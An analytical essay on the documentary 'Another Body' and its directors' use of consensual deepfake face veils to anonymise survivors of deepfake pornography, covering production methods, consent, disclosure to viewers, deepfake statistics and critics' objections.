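# Reuben Hamlyn and the Use of Deepfakes to Protect Documentary Subjects in "Another Body"

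## The film and how it disguised its subjects

*Another Body* is a 2023 documentary about a student who finds deepfake pornography of herself online. A deepfake is a video or image in which machine learning has replaced or altered a person's face, body or voice. Deepfake pornography puts someone into a sexual scene this way, and the women in this film did not consent to it. The directors, Sophie Compton and Reuben Hamlyn, used the same kind of software to replace the student's face with that of a consenting actor, so that strangers cannot recognise her. Viewers watch the disguised student for a while before they learn that her face has been replaced.

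Both directors are British, and this was the first feature for each. Hamlyn, a Londoner based in New York, had made the short film *Roger* (2019), about a service-app worker who tries to form a relationship with a client, and an experimental documentary about masculinity in professional wrestling. Compton had directed plays and led activist campaigns, according to the biographies in *Another Body*, a page from Impact Partners, one of the film's backers. The project began when Hamlyn came across the deepfake problem while researching the alt-right on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and took it to Compton, as she recalled in GirlTalkHQ's *A Dive Into The Danger Of Deepfakes, In New Documentary ‘Another Body’*.

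Compton told Dazed that the directors spent about three months on the board (Smith, 2023). Hamlyn told Eye For Film that a specialist suggested running single frames from the videos through an image search. One frame led to a Pornhub profile with a woman's full name on it. The directors could tell that the videos were fakes but not whether she knew about them, and they worried about being the first to tell her. They consulted a lawyer and several survivors of deepfake pornography, then wrote to her, offering legal and psychological resources first and mentioning the film last. She had already known for a week or two. Compton said she agreed to take part after one call, while Hamlyn said it took a few conversations.

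In the film she is "Taylor", an engineering student. A friend sends her a link, and she finds her own face, taken from her social media, in six pornographic videos. According to Apple TV's *Another Body*, the videos are on a profile that impersonates her, lists her real name, college and home town, and invites men to contact her. The police ask what she did to provoke it. She then learns that a fellow student, "Julia", is also a target, and the two women investigate together. Their search leads them to a former friend whom the film calls "Mike". They believe he made the videos, probably in revenge after both of them stopped acting as his stand-in therapists. The directors believe it too, and Compton has said they would defend every statement in the film in court, but the accusation has not been proven. Taylor finds no legal route to justice. Police decline to pursue such cases, The Film Stage's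 *SXSW Review* explains, on the principle that the video shows "another body", which gives the film its title.

The film premiered on 11 March 2023 at South by Southwest (SXSW), a festival in Austin, Texas. The jury gave it a special award for innovation in storytelling. The citation that SXSW (2023) published is mostly about the disguise, which the jurors thought showed both the power and the dangers of deepfakes. The film opened in American cinemas in October 2023 and in Canadian and British ones in November. The BBC broadcast it in February 2024 under a longer title, *Another Body: My AI Porn Nightmare*. The Irish Times' *Another Body* (2024) called the film "upsetting yet gripping". Compton told GirlTalkHQ that many streaming companies and distributors were no longer supporting independent documentaries, and that the team had to build the release "piece by piece".

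### Why Taylor could not show her face

"From the beginning we knew we would deepfake her," Hamlyn told Mullen in *Another Body Shows the Darker Side of Deepfakes and AI*, an interview for the Canadian magazine POV. He said very few survivors had spoken publicly at that time because those who did met with a great deal of abuse. 4chan has a reputation for mob harassment, and the directors did not want to expose their subjects to it. Taylor was already getting a flood of messages from strangers who had found the fake profile when Compton and Hamlyn wrote to her. The directors also expected trouble for themselves and took advice from cybersecurity experts before the film came out.

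So the film could not have been made without anonymity. Compton told Martin (2023), in *SXSW 2023*, an interview for the magazine Cinema Femme, that she doubted Taylor would ever have started without it. Taylor's anonymity also helps conceal Mike, the man she accuses, because anyone who could identify her would be much closer to identifying him. When asked about defamation, Hamlyn answered that the film does not use Mike's real name.

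The drawbacks of older disguises help explain why the film used deepfakes. Journalists have protected sources for decades by blurring faces, filming people in silhouette and modulating their voices, which VFX Voice's *Unveiling the Truth About the LGBTQ Purge in Welcome to Chechnya* (2021) lists as the usual techniques. These are cheap and effective at hiding identity, but blurring removes the facial expressions that show viewers what a person feels. *Protected by Deepfakes* makes the common complaint that audiences struggle to connect with blurred faces and distorted voices. Shadow and silhouette preserve posture and gesture but also hide the face, and they require someone to arrange the lights, which is difficult when a subject records herself alone.

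Re-enactment restores a whole human face, but viewers see an actor's idea of how Taylor reacted instead of her own reaction. Animation drawn over real footage keeps her movements, but her expression is limited to what the artist manages to draw. Any of these losses would weaken a film that spends much of its 80 minutes with one young woman talking to a camera.

Hamlyn also wanted to demonstrate the technology. He told Mullen that many people had only seen silly deepfakes that do not look real, such as Nicolas Cage's face on Arnold Schwarzenegger's body. When viewers learn that the face they took for Taylor's is a deepfake, they see for themselves how good the software has become, which a blur could not have shown them. Taylor liked the idea because, as an engineer, she enjoyed new technology and wanted to reclaim deepfakes.

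### From Taylor's camera to the actor's face

The directors use "face veil" for both the disguise and the actor whose face is used. Here, "face veil" means only the disguise, and "face actor" means the person who agrees to lend their face for it.

The work starts with Taylor filming herself. Hamlyn gave Eye For Film two reasons for this. Taylor had problems with her mental health, and the directors did not want to bring in a crew at vulnerable moments; with her own camera, she could choose when and how to talk. Video diaries also suited the subject, because people who make deepfakes take their raw material from what women post of themselves online. Self-filming also allowed the production to continue through the pandemic, largely at a distance. Although Taylor's own footage is central, the film also includes conventional interviews and credits a cinematographer.

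The face actors came through the casting agency Casting Double. Elizabeth Woodward, one of the producers, told Martin that the team looked for actors who were activists of some kind. The deepfake artist Fernando Sánchez Liste then put the actors' faces onto the footage of Taylor and Julia. He and Woodward had used the technique in *You Resemble Me*, a fiction film that was finished first, although *Another Body* was started earlier.

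The film's makers say little about the software. Compton told GirlTalkHQ that they trained an AI only to replace Taylor's face with an actor's, and that everyone had agreed to let the data be captured and used. She did not name the program. The following therefore describes how common face-swap tools generally work, and Sánchez Liste may have used a different method.

A face swap needs two collections of pictures, here one of Taylor and one of the actor. The program has an encoder, which compresses each picture into a short list of numbers, and two decoders, which rebuild the picture from that list. One decoder is trained only on Taylor's pictures and the other only on the actor's. After each attempt, the program compares the rebuilt face with the original and adjusts itself to reduce the difference. Because both faces pass through the same encoder, its numbers come to describe mainly things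 that vary in any face, such as how far the mouth is open, where the eyes point, how the head is tilted and where the light falls. The actor's decoder learns what is specific to her face, such as the shape of her nose.

Then the artist swaps the decoders. If $E$ is the encoder and $D_T$ and $D_A$ are the decoders for Taylor and the actor, training makes $D_T(E(x)) \approx x$ for a picture $x$ of Taylor and $D_A(E(y)) \approx y$ for a picture $y$ of the actor. The film uses $D_A(E(x))$, which shows the actor's face with the expression Taylor had in frame $x$. The program does this for every frame, and the artist blends each new face into the original shot.

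Creative Bloq's *Uncovering deepfakes* describes how this was done for another production, an ITV documentary about the campaigner Georgia Harrison. To put Harrison's face on a model's body, the effects studio Lux Aeterna filmed her speaking sentences that together contain every sound in English while she turned her head to different angles. It also copied the lighting and camera set-up of the model's footage so that it needed fewer pictures. Training took days, followed by colour correction and clean-up. Taylor's diaries were probably harder to work with, because a studio can match its lights to a planned shoot more easily than to whatever light a student has when she decides to talk.

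The pornographic videos put Taylor's face onto footage of someone else, so she appeared to do things she had never done. The documentary reverses the swap by putting someone else's face onto footage of Taylor, so the actions on screen are her own. Hamlyn was referring to this when he told Smith that "when you see Taylor smile in the film, that's the original Taylor smiling".

The way the deepfake works partly supports his claim. Taylor determines when the smile comes and roughly how wide it is, but its appearance depends on the actor's pictures. Creative Bloq notes that a program cannot produce a convincing smile for a person without pictures of that person smiling. A fleeting or unusual expression may well come out blander than Taylor's own if the actor's footage has no close match.

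Compton told the interviewer Anne Brodie that flaws in a face swap tend to show in the blinking, along the edges of the face and around the mouth. She added that the human eye can no longer detect the good ones. Screen Daily's *Eye-opening doc about the growing threat of online deepfake pornography* described the film's veils as "unsettlingly realistic".

### What else the filmmakers changed

A face swap leaves much identifying material untouched, so the film also gives Taylor, Julia and Mike false names. Screen Daily reports that locations appear as digital renderings and key characters as avatars, and that the subjects stay disguised in the interviews as well as the diaries.

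The filmmakers also recreated all the explicit footage with actors, so the film does not expose new viewers to the original videos. They found it hard to decide how much of this material to show, and Hamlyn told Mullen that their view shifted during production. They did not want to be gratuitous, but Noelle Martin, whom Hamlyn described as the first person to speak out about being a target of deepfakes, urged them not to shy away from the horror of it.

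It is less clear how much the team changed the on-screen messages. Compton told Martin, the Cinema Femme interviewer, that most of them are "re-written versions of the original message with just the names changed", but rewriting a message could involve much more than changing names. She said the team generally altered only identifying details and otherwise showed things as they happened. She gave the example of the person who first alerted Taylor, who was a college friend both in life and in the film.

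Hamlyn told Eye For Film that the team obtained the police report and a recording of Taylor's original call to the police. They left the report out because they wanted the survivors to lead the film, but he said it reflected her account.

In all of these interviews, Compton and Hamlyn talk about faces but never say whether the voices are the women's own. Hamlyn told Martin that Taylor "wanted to use her voice", but he was talking about her decision to speak out. The Film Stage's reviewer contrasts the film with documentaries that mask faces and voices in a distracting way, so the speech evidently sounds natural, but it may not be the women's own. befores & afters (2021) reported that *Welcome to Chechnya*, an earlier documentary that gave its subjects new faces, also used fabricated voices.

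## Consent as the line between protective and abusive deepfakes

Taylor's disguise and the videos that made it necessary came out of the same kind of software. Hamlyn explained why he accepts one and condemns the other in his November 2023 interview with Smith of Dazed. Set out as premises, his argument is roughly this:

1. Deepfake technology "isn't intrinsically evil". People can use it well or badly.
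2. At the moment most people use it to cause harm: 96% of deepfakes online are non-consensual pornography.
3. A use is acceptable if, above all, everyone involved consents to it. For a face veil, that means the subject and the face actor.
4. Taylor, Julia and their face actors consented.

The film's deepfakes are therefore acceptable if the filmmakers also met Hamlyn's other conditions, which were to work with care and to tell the audience what they had done.

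Compton likewise told GirlTalkHQ that the trouble with deepfakes is how people use them "to violate consent". She contrasted the film's single-purpose AI with large models like ChatGPT, which she said had scraped millions of pieces of data without permission. The directors apply the same test of consent to pornography. Hamlyn told Eye For Film (Kermode, 2023) that he does not object to consensual pornography and wants to close only the sites that exist to host nonconsensual material.

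In *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, the philosopher Benn (2025) gives a reason to focus on consent. Benn argues that the usual complaint about abusive pornography, that someone suffered abuse in its making, does not apply to deepfakes because the woman shown never took part in the sexual act. Defamation does not explain the wrong either, because a picture of someone in a sexual scene need not show her as depraved or ridiculous. Nor does privacy, since a faked scene reveals nothing about her private life. Benn concludes that the maker wrongs her by using her image for pornography without her consent.

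If Benn is right, missing consent is enough to make deepfake pornography wrong. But Hamlyn also needs consent, together with care and honesty, to be enough to make a deepfake acceptable. Benn's argument doesn't support that second claim, which is harder to show.

### Where the 96% and 90% come from

The 96% figure comes from *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report by Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that developed deepfake detection. In June and July 2019, Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online. Of these, 13,254 were on sites devoted to deepfake pornography and 802 were on mainstream pornography sites, together 96% of the total. Hamlyn quoted the figure in the present tense four years later.

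The figure also covers only deepfakes that were easy to find. The researchers located the dedicated sites through Google and links on deepfake forums. On YouTube, a search for "deepfake" mostly returned videos about deepfakes, so they counted only channels that specialised in making them. They probably missed many harmless face swaps by people who had made only one or two. IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* reported that they largely skipped the dark web and rarely looked beyond the English-speaking internet. They may therefore have missed pornography as well.

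Ajder and colleagues called all the pornography non-consensual, but they describe no check of whether anyone had agreed to it. That assumption is reasonable for film stars and K-pop singers. Nearly everyone they identified worked in entertainment, but this is weak evidence about women like Taylor because the researchers looked up professions in Wikidata, a public database in which an ordinary student would have no entry.

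The sourcing for the 90% figure is vaguer. Hamlyn gave it to Kermode in March 2023 without a source, and the film's producers gave it to GirlTalkHQ, which printed it in the same article as Compton's 96%. In *“Another Body” Takes Aim At Deepfake Porn*, a report on a festival screening, Nieberg credits it to "several studies" without naming them.

The best recent figure for the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic is 98%. Euronews (2023) took it from a study of 95,820 deepfake videos by a website that offers protection against identity fraud, and added that 99% of the people targeted in the pornography were women. FactCheckNI, a Northern Irish fact-checking service, traced figures that politicians had quoted in the Northern Ireland Assembly to the same study and identified the company behind it as Security Hero. Like Deeptrace, Security Hero has a commercial interest in people worrying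 about deepfakes. A count of a single site gives a better idea of the growth. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) reports that MrDeepFakes alone hosted about 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people in November 2023, about three times as many videos as Deeptrace had found anywhere.

This account is now somewhat out of date. Indicator, which covers online deception, reports that from 2023 general-purpose AI models let anyone make a fake nude from one photograph, and that MrDeepFakes has since closed. Deeptrace and Security Hero counted only videos, so their figures exclude these images.

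Hamlyn's conclusion does not depend on the share of deepfakes that are abusive. If only half were, that would not make Taylor's face veil any better or worse. The figures matter more for his separate claim that journalists worry too much about faked politicians and too little about the women whom deepfakes already harm.

### Reclaiming the technology

The directors also claim that a survivor who uses a deepfake to tell her story takes the technology back from the people who used it against her. Compton told Martin that Taylor saw the activist potential in this from the start and that it "really spoke to her as a victim".

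The critic Savina Petkova, writing for the site agoodmovietowatch, reads the film the same way. In her reading, the film turns the hijacking of Taylor's image against the abuser, because her disguise lets her look for him and eventually name him, though the public hears only the name "Mike". Petkova adds that this approach may have been the only way to make the documentary without further violating women and their images.

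The face veil let Taylor choose to hide her face from strangers, a choice she was denied when the fake profile exposed it. The disguise does not take down the original videos, however. Her enthusiasm, which the public knows of only through the directors, is also weak evidence of how survivors in general would feel. Another survivor might find a second deepfake repellent, even one made on her behalf.

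### Taylor's consent

Compton told Mullen that the directors wrote to Taylor about a month after someone had made deepfakes of her. According to both directors, she agreed within a few conversations, and she was struggling with her mental health at the time. A university ethics committee would probably hesitate over consent given so quickly by someone in that position.

She also could not have known what she was agreeing to, because the directors did not know either. Hamlyn told Kermode that they expected to make a 30-minute short. The search for Mike, which takes up much of the finished film, came later.

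Taylor did not know that the directors had also found deepfakes of Julia, contacted her, and seen that she went to the same university. They interviewed both women without putting them in touch, and the two eventually found out about each other on their own. Telling Taylor would have given away Julia's secret, so I think most people would forgive the silence, but it also gave the film one of its best twists and left Taylor without the company of someone in the same situation.

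The directors could offer Taylor a way to keep consenting, or to stop, as the film changed. Their first message included resources, and she controlled her own camera. She also had therapy that was separate from the production, so that her support would not seem to depend on "her delivering", as Compton put it. When she investigated the videos, the team stayed on the call in case she needed them. She did not want to confront the police again with the evidence she had found, and the directors respected that.

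The interviews do not mention any right for Taylor to approve or block the finished film. David France, the director of *Welcome to Chechnya*, told Hogg of VFX Voice that his subjects gave only a conditional release, then reviewed their disguised scenes and had the final sign-off. That arrangement is better than consent given only at the start for a film whose whole defence is consent, because a subject can judge a disguise only after seeing it. Taylor may have had a similar arrangement that nobody asked about. She went to the White House with the filmmakers in 2023, which suggests that she did not regret taking part.

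### The face actors and the recreated pornography

A face actor can consent much more easily, because she hears about the job from a casting agency and can turn it down. But afterwards her face stays attached to a story of abuse that happened to someone else. One Apple TV listing credits the actor as "Taylor Klein", the survivor's full pseudonym, as if she had played an ordinary role. Another credits her as "Taylor's Faceveil Actress", which is clearer. Someone who sees only a clip could easily mistake her for the woman in the pornographic videos, and a harasser looking for Taylor might find the actor instead.

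A program trained on an actor's face can also put it on new footage she has never seen. According to King's College London, the film scholar Christopher Holliday has warned that actors could lose control of their image and voice in this way, and end up in work they neither agreed to nor were paid for. Compton told GirlTalkHQ that contracts should specify how a production may use someone's data and for how long. She was talking about the film industry in general and did not describe the contracts of the actors in *Another Body*.

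The face actors had to consent to more than the use of their faces as a veil. According to In Review Online, the filmmakers made deepfake pornography featuring the actors, blurred the more graphic parts and placed it on staged 4chan threads and Pornhub pages. The reviewer presumed that everyone involved had agreed, but found it "slightly unseemly" to go to such lengths to show how common the problem is.

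Hamlyn told Mullen that many people do not understand this kind of pornography and "you need to show it in some way to convince them". Noelle Martin's advice not to shy away from the horror carries weight because she had been a target herself. The streaming site Twitch draws the line elsewhere and removes explicit deepfakes even when a streamer shows them to express outrage, according to Hadero (2023), in *A.I. race prompts fears of deepfake porn proliferating*.

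If the actors agreed specifically to the sexual images, the film did not do to them what someone did to Taylor. Benn argues that consent to an act is not consent to a sexual image of it. By the same reasoning, an actor who agrees to the use of her face in a diary has not thereby agreed to its use in pornography. But the reviewer's discomfort was about whether the film needed the images, and the actors' agreement cannot settle that.

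### The people whose bodies appear

The "other body" in the film's title belongs to a real person. 404 Media's *Laws About Deepfakes Can’t Leave Sex Workers Behind* argues that there are "at least two people in every deepfake", the person whose face appears and the person whose face it covers, who is almost always a porn performer. None of the counts above include these performers as targets.

MIT Technology Review reports that one of them, Jennifer, ran a new professional headshot through a facial recognition program in 2023 and discovered that someone had used her body in deepfake pornography. Anne Craanen, a researcher at the think tank ISD, uses the term "embodied harms" for the physical and psychological damage such images do, including body dysmorphia and self-censorship.

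The consent test works well in this case. Jennifer agreed to make her own videos, but nobody asked her about the fakes. Even if the woman whose face appeared had agreed, Jennifer would still have a complaint. On Benn's theory, this is because a photograph keeps a material connection to the person who stood in front of the camera, even after someone has altered it so that nobody can recognise her. Theories based on reputation or mistaken identity have much more trouble explaining the complaint of a performer whom viewers cannot identify.

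Mike is a harder case for a rule that everyone must consent. In Review Online notes that the film hides his face behind an avatar, and nothing suggests that he agreed to appear in any form. But showing his real face would have been far worse for him because the accusation is unproven. "All parties" in Hamlyn's rule therefore has to mean the people who give the film their image or testimony, and the film's treatment of Mike needs a separate justification.

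Consent is also the test in UK law. The Online Safety Act 2023 covers sharing an intimate image that shows or "appears to show" someone who has not consented, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 covers creating or requesting one. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 prohibits publishing such images without consent and, as the detection company Reality Defender notes, gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a report.

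### A different word, and a different choice

Ryan Laney, who supervised the visual effects on *Welcome to Chechnya*, would not call work like this a "deepfake". He told Hogg that the film's disguises used a similar deep-learning idea, but that "deepfakes are inherently non-consensual", whereas his team had been open with everyone about what it was doing.

Laney and Hamlyn disagree largely about words, since both accept face replacement when the people involved agree to it, but the definition does have consequences. If deepfakes are non-consensual by definition, Hamlyn is wrong that the technology can produce good deepfakes, and asking what percentage are abusive is pointless because the answer is always 100. A platform that banned "deepfakes" would allow *Another Body* under Laney's definition but might remove it under Hamlyn's. However, a moderator could not apply Laney's definition just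 by watching the video, because she would first have to find out who had agreed to what.

Hamlyn's usage seems better because it leaves consent to be checked in each case, whereas Laney's term implies the answer. It also suits his wish to demonstrate the technology to viewers.

The makers of *My Blonde GF*, a short British documentary about the poet Helen Mort, objected more seriously to this approach. Someone had turned photographs of Mort into sexual images. *OKRE Final Report* (Mort, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team set out to use deepfakes in the film, working with Absolute Post, an effects company that had made them for a Dove advertising campaign. Afroditi Pina, a forensic psychologist on the project, warned that deepfaking Mort carried a serious risk of traumatising her again. The first attempt was so disturbing that the team dropped the idea. They then tried imitating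 a deepfake's unblinking stare and adding computer glitches, but these made the story confusing.

They kept two simpler effects. In one, Mort stands small in a black space under the perpetrator's words, and in the other her reflection turns a moment after she does. The team concluded that it had found no ethical and empowering way to tell her story with deepfakes.

This does not refute Hamlyn, because the subjects of the two films had different needs. Mort appears under her own name, so she did not need a disguise, and a deepfake would have manipulated her face again. A face veil removes Taylor's face from the footage. The concerns about trauma might still apply to a survivor who disliked seeing a stranger's face on her own body, which is a good reason to show her a test before she commits.

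*My Blonde GF* more directly challenges Hamlyn's claim that viewers need to see the pornography. The film never shows the images. The crew used a device that let only Mort see them while she appeared to look straight into the camera, and she described what she saw. Pina, who had studied such abuse for years, said the footage made the abuse feel vivid to her again. She is only one expert and was part of the project, but her reaction suggests that an audience can grasp the harm without a reconstruction.

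The team was also strict about who could consent. Mort wanted her young son in the film because the abuse had affected their relationship, and Morris, the director, at first saw no need to hide him. Pina objected that a child could not agree to the risk. The team kept him in the film but left out his face and edited the sound so that Mort says "my son" instead of his name.

About six months after Mort's interview, a different production, with no known connection to *Another Body*, came to her house to film her. She had agreed in writing to take part on the condition that she would not share the images. The producers pressed her to show them anyway. She half gave in and left the room, then came back and told them to get out. She doubted she would have had the strength to do it without her experience on *My Blonde GF*, where she had felt in charge.

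## Truth and disclosure when a face is replaced

Even if everyone on screen consented, the audience did not know at first that faces had been replaced. Documentary viewers expect a film to be true in some sense, and both directors have said that *Another Body* is. Hamlyn told Smith that the software carries "the real emotional expression of the subject" onto someone else's face, so "there's an emotional truth to what you're watching". Compton made a claim about the facts, telling Martin that "we only changed the details that were identifying" and that the team wanted to reflect "the exact truth and the spirit of the story".

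Those are two standards, because a film can keep to the spirit of a story while changing much of it. Whether the directors met either one depends on what a viewer wants to be true. The viewer may care about testimony (whether events happened as Taylor describes them), expression (whether the face on screen shows how Taylor looked as she spoke), or identity (who is speaking).

### What a face veil preserves

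A face swap doesn't change Taylor's words, so it preserves her testimony, but her anonymity makes that testimony harder to check. A witness who appears under her own name stakes her reputation on what she says, and people who know her can contradict her. With Taylor, viewers have to trust the directors, who know who she is and have read the police report. The same problem arises with a source in silhouette or an unnamed source in a newspaper, so deepfakes don't cause it.

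Ordinary editing can affect testimony more than a face veil does. Hamlyn told Mullen that, to streamline the film, the team cut a scene in which the police give Taylor a detective because of a personal connection. He said that this never normally happens, and that the police still dealt with her badly. The finished film includes a warning call from the police to the man the women accuse, according to Cagey Films' *Sophie Compton & Reuben Hamlyn's Another Body (2023)*. Even so, viewers probably think the police did less for Taylor than they did. Compton was talking about what the team changed, so her statement does not cover this cut.

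Hamlyn's claim is about expression, and it mostly holds, although some of Taylor's expressions may look blander than they were. Bräunig, who worked on *Welcome to Chechnya*, told an audience at IDFA, the Amsterdam documentary festival, that the new face is like "a glove that is latching onto the anatomy of the original face". The comparison fits because a glove moves with the hand but also hides some of it.

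The term "emotional truth" also overstates what the software can do. The veil preserves Taylor's visible behaviour, so if she put on a brave smile for the camera, it would copy the smile. Viewers still have to judge what she felt, as they would if they could see her real face.

The veil is meant to falsify identity by showing viewers the wrong face. Viewers can see that a face has been blurred, but they cannot see a good veil, so they depend on the filmmakers to tell them about it. The disguise may also preserve more of Taylor's identity than the filmmakers intend. *PerFace* (2025), a computer-science paper on anonymising faces, notes that people may see a strong resemblance between the original face and the swapped one, or even take them for the same person, when recognition software counts them as different. Someone who knows Taylor could therefore recognise her even if software does not.

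### The Dartmouth study

The most relevant evidence on how viewers respond to a swapped face comes from *Welcome to Chechnya*, David France's 2020 documentary about LGBTQ people escaping persecution. Showing his subjects' faces would have endangered their lives, but France worried that a bad disguise would trigger the uncanny valley effect, the unease people feel at a face that looks almost human. He asked Thalia Wheatley, a professor of psychological and brain sciences at Dartmouth College, to test the options.

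Dartmouth's *Thalia Wheatley's Lab Helps Film Disguise Persecuted Activists* (2020) describes how Wheatley and a graduate student, Chris Welker, showed students four versions of one clip from the film. In one version, software had replaced the whole face. Another had the new face but kept the person's own eyes, a third turned the person into a cartoon-like character, and the fourth was the unaltered footage, for comparison. Because the unaltered footage could have endangered the person, the students had to log on to a secure website and finish in one session. They then filled in a survey about how the images seemed to them. Daily Times reports that 109 students took part and that the aim was to find the treatment that best conveyed empathy and avoided the uncanny valley.

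The students consistently judged the full swap the most natural, and France used it. Wheatley had expected the version with the real eyes to do best, since earlier research had found that people look to the eyes for signs of a conscious mind, but most students said "something seemed off" about it. Welker suspected a mismatch they could not consciously identify, for instance between how light fell on the new face and on the real eyes.

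This is encouraging for Hamlyn, but it does not test his claim. The students rated how natural a face looked, and a face can look natural while showing a weaker smile than the person's real one. To test for emotional truth, researchers would have to show the original footage to one group and the swapped footage to another, ask both groups what the person was feeling and how strongly, and compare the answers. Using Taylor's diaries would mean showing strangers her face, but volunteers who don't need anonymity could stand in for her.

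The result may not apply to *Another Body*. A different artist made its face veils, and viewers see them for much of the film's 80 minutes rather than in one clip. A disguise that passes in a short scene may start to bother viewers over an hour. Dartmouth also gives no scores and leaves it unclear whether the students rated the full swap above even the unaltered footage. If they did, that would raise the question of what they meant by "natural". The Dartmouth (2020), the college's student newspaper, reported that a preprint was online and that the journal *Perception* was reviewing the paper.

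None of the four versions used blurring, so the study cannot show that a face veil works better than the older disguises. *Investigating the Perception of Facial Anonymization Techniques in 360° Videos* (2024) partly fills that gap by reporting that blurring or blocking out faces reduced viewers' sense of being present in the scene, while face swapping did not. But these were street videos, in which the faces belong to passers-by, and viewers did not have to follow a swapped face through a long and painful story.

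A result from Casey Becker of the University of Pittsburgh is more worrying for the directors. The title of Becker's April 2025 talk, listed in World Wide's *uncanny valley*, states that deepfake expressions trigger the brain's uncanny-valley response "even when they are not recognised as fake". If the same is true of face veils, some viewers may feel slightly uneasy about Taylor before they know why. However, Becker used neural networks to generate the expressions, whereas the expressions on the veil come from Taylor, so a face veil might cause less unease.

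### Disclosure after fifteen minutes

Hamlyn told Smith that it is "very important to have that disclosure with the audience". The disclosure comes around the 15-minute mark, according to In Review Online, when the woman viewers know as Taylor explains that neither the name nor the face is hers.

Reviewers differ on when the film discloses its use of AI. The Film Stage wrote that the directors reveal it "upfront", Film Review Daily wrote "not long into the film", and Mullen wrote "partway through". Cagey Films places it where the two women begin their investigation. Most of these descriptions roughly fit the 15-minute mark, but "upfront" is generous because nearly a fifth of the film has passed by then.

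The case for delaying disclosure is that Hamlyn's demonstration of the technology works best on viewers who don't know about it. If a caption had disclosed the deepfake at the start, viewers would have searched the edges of Taylor's face for flaws, and many would have concluded that they could have spotted the fake without being told.

Hamlyn told Kermode that people have learned to distrust photographs but are "still a little bit more trained to perceive video as reality". He recalled that one person commented that a video of Taylor might be a deepfake, while everyone else treated it as real. The strangers who contacted her assumed that she had published it herself. The audience makes a similar mistake for 15 minutes, and probably learns more about her predicament that way than from a statistic. Benji Wilson of the Telegraph called the disguise "a neat piece of table-turning". In an excerpt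 from his review on Rotten Tomatoes, he praised the directors' restraint and said that using the disguise more heavily would have been "an unnecessary gimmick".

In October 2023, Hamlyn raised another difficulty on the International Documentary Association panel *Ethics, Anonymity & Deep Fakes*. NAB Amplify quotes him as saying that disclosure is complex and can disrupt "the emotional process of the film". If he meant this as a reason to delay disclosure, it is a weak one, because a caption before the first scene would interrupt nothing, while a reveal after 15 minutes interrupts the film just as viewers are becoming attached to Taylor.

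The case against delaying disclosure is that the directors won viewers' trust with a face they knew to be false. For a quarter of an hour, the film does not meet Hamlyn's own condition for an acceptable deepfake. When viewers learn that the filmmakers were willing to mislead them for effect, they have reason to question everything else on screen.

Some people also see only part of a film. Raquel Vazquez Llorente, a human rights lawyer who spoke on the same panel, warned of "context collapse", when a clip circulates without the material that explains it. A clip from the opening of *Another Body* contains no explanation, and someone who turned on the BBC broadcast 20 minutes late could have missed the reveal.

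Psychologists face a similar problem when an experiment works only if participants do not know its purpose. They generally accept deception if it does little harm and the researchers explain it fully afterwards. By that standard, the film's delay in disclosing the deepfake seems fine. Viewers lose very little by believing in the wrong face for 15 minutes, and many never believed in it, because reviews and festival publicity had already mentioned the disguise.

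The explanation is less satisfactory. It covers Taylor's name and face, but the critic at Film Review Daily was still unsure whose voices were on the soundtrack. The directors could have kept their surprise and then told viewers everything they had changed.

### What the critics objected to

Most critics liked the film, though several of them had doubts about the disguise. Rotten Tomatoes counts 91% of 33 reviews as positive, and Metacritic gives it 67 out of 100 based on five.

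Lisa Kennedy wrote in The New York Times that the filmmakers were compassionate and transparent, but that using deepfakes to protect Taylor and Julia still raises ethical questions the film "doesn't quite resolve". The directors generally answer such questions by pointing to consent, which explains why they think they treated Taylor and the face actors properly. Consent is a weaker justification for how they treated the audience, because viewers cannot agree in advance to a surprise.

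Film Review Daily had a more specific complaint. Its critic accepted the false name and saw a good reason for the false face, but thought it mattered "because we don't know where it ends". Are the voices the women's own? If actors are speaking, do they repeat the women's words exactly or paraphrase them? Cagey Films says viewers hear the women's "actual voices", but doesn't explain how its critic knows.

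Compton comes closest to an answer when she says that the team changed only identifying details. But a voice is an identifying detail, so her rule would have allowed the team to replace it. On a panel with both directors, Vazquez Llorente said that audiences find it very difficult to detect voice cloning, and asked how filmmakers should disclose it. Neither director seems to have answered that question for their own film.

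The critic at Film Review Daily also disliked the shots that act out what Taylor is describing, often from contrived camera angles, and felt that they made real experiences seem unreal. No reply from the directors has turned up. Cagey Films asked whether the face swap itself moves the film away from documentary and towards dramatisation. In the diaries it mostly doesn't, because the reactions are Taylor's. The criticism applies better to the acted shots, which the directors could have left out without risking anyone's anonymity.

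Critics also disagree about whether Taylor's expression survives the swap. In Review Online's critic found something "undeniably dead-eyed" in her otherwise warm and forceful delivery, noticeable even before the reveal. The critic wrote this after learning about the veil, so hindsight may have sharpened the memory, but the description is close to what the Dartmouth students said about the clip with the real eyes, and to what Becker's result would predict. Face-swap programs usually train on the face as a whole and give no extra weight to the eyes, which may be part of the trouble. The Cagey Films reviewer had no such reaction and thought the technology had come a long way since the uncanny faces of *The Polar Express*, a computer-animated film from 2004. The "dead-eyed" charge is the most direct challenge to Hamlyn's claim, because an expression with lifeless eyes has lost some of its emotional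 truth. The directors do not appear to have answered it.

In Review Online also warned, more broadly, that the filmmakers had "further muddied the waters" about how far someone can alter documentary footage, and had opened the door to "far more nefarious applications". The second claim is hard to believe, because the people who make abusive deepfakes already had the tools and did not need a documentary to show them how to use them. A more plausible risk is that less careful filmmakers will copy the method and cite *Another Body* as a precedent.

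Hamlyn also worries about trust. NAB Amplify quotes him as saying that synthetic media (images, video or sound made or altered with AI) is "dissolving trust in imagery", and that this trust is "the foundation of our medium". He says filmmakers have a responsibility to educate audiences so that people understand these uses when they see them again.

However, education may not restore the trust. Viewers learn from the reveal that a convincing face can be false, which gives them a reason to doubt the next witness too, even one who appears undisguised. Vazquez Llorente said on the panel that synthetic media has already made it easier to dismiss real footage. To avoid adding to that problem, filmmakers would have to teach viewers when to believe a video as well as when to doubt it. A complete account of what was real in *Another Body* would have been a good example. The film's effect on public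 trust is probably tiny, since it took only about $13,600 in American cinemas, according to Rotten Tomatoes.

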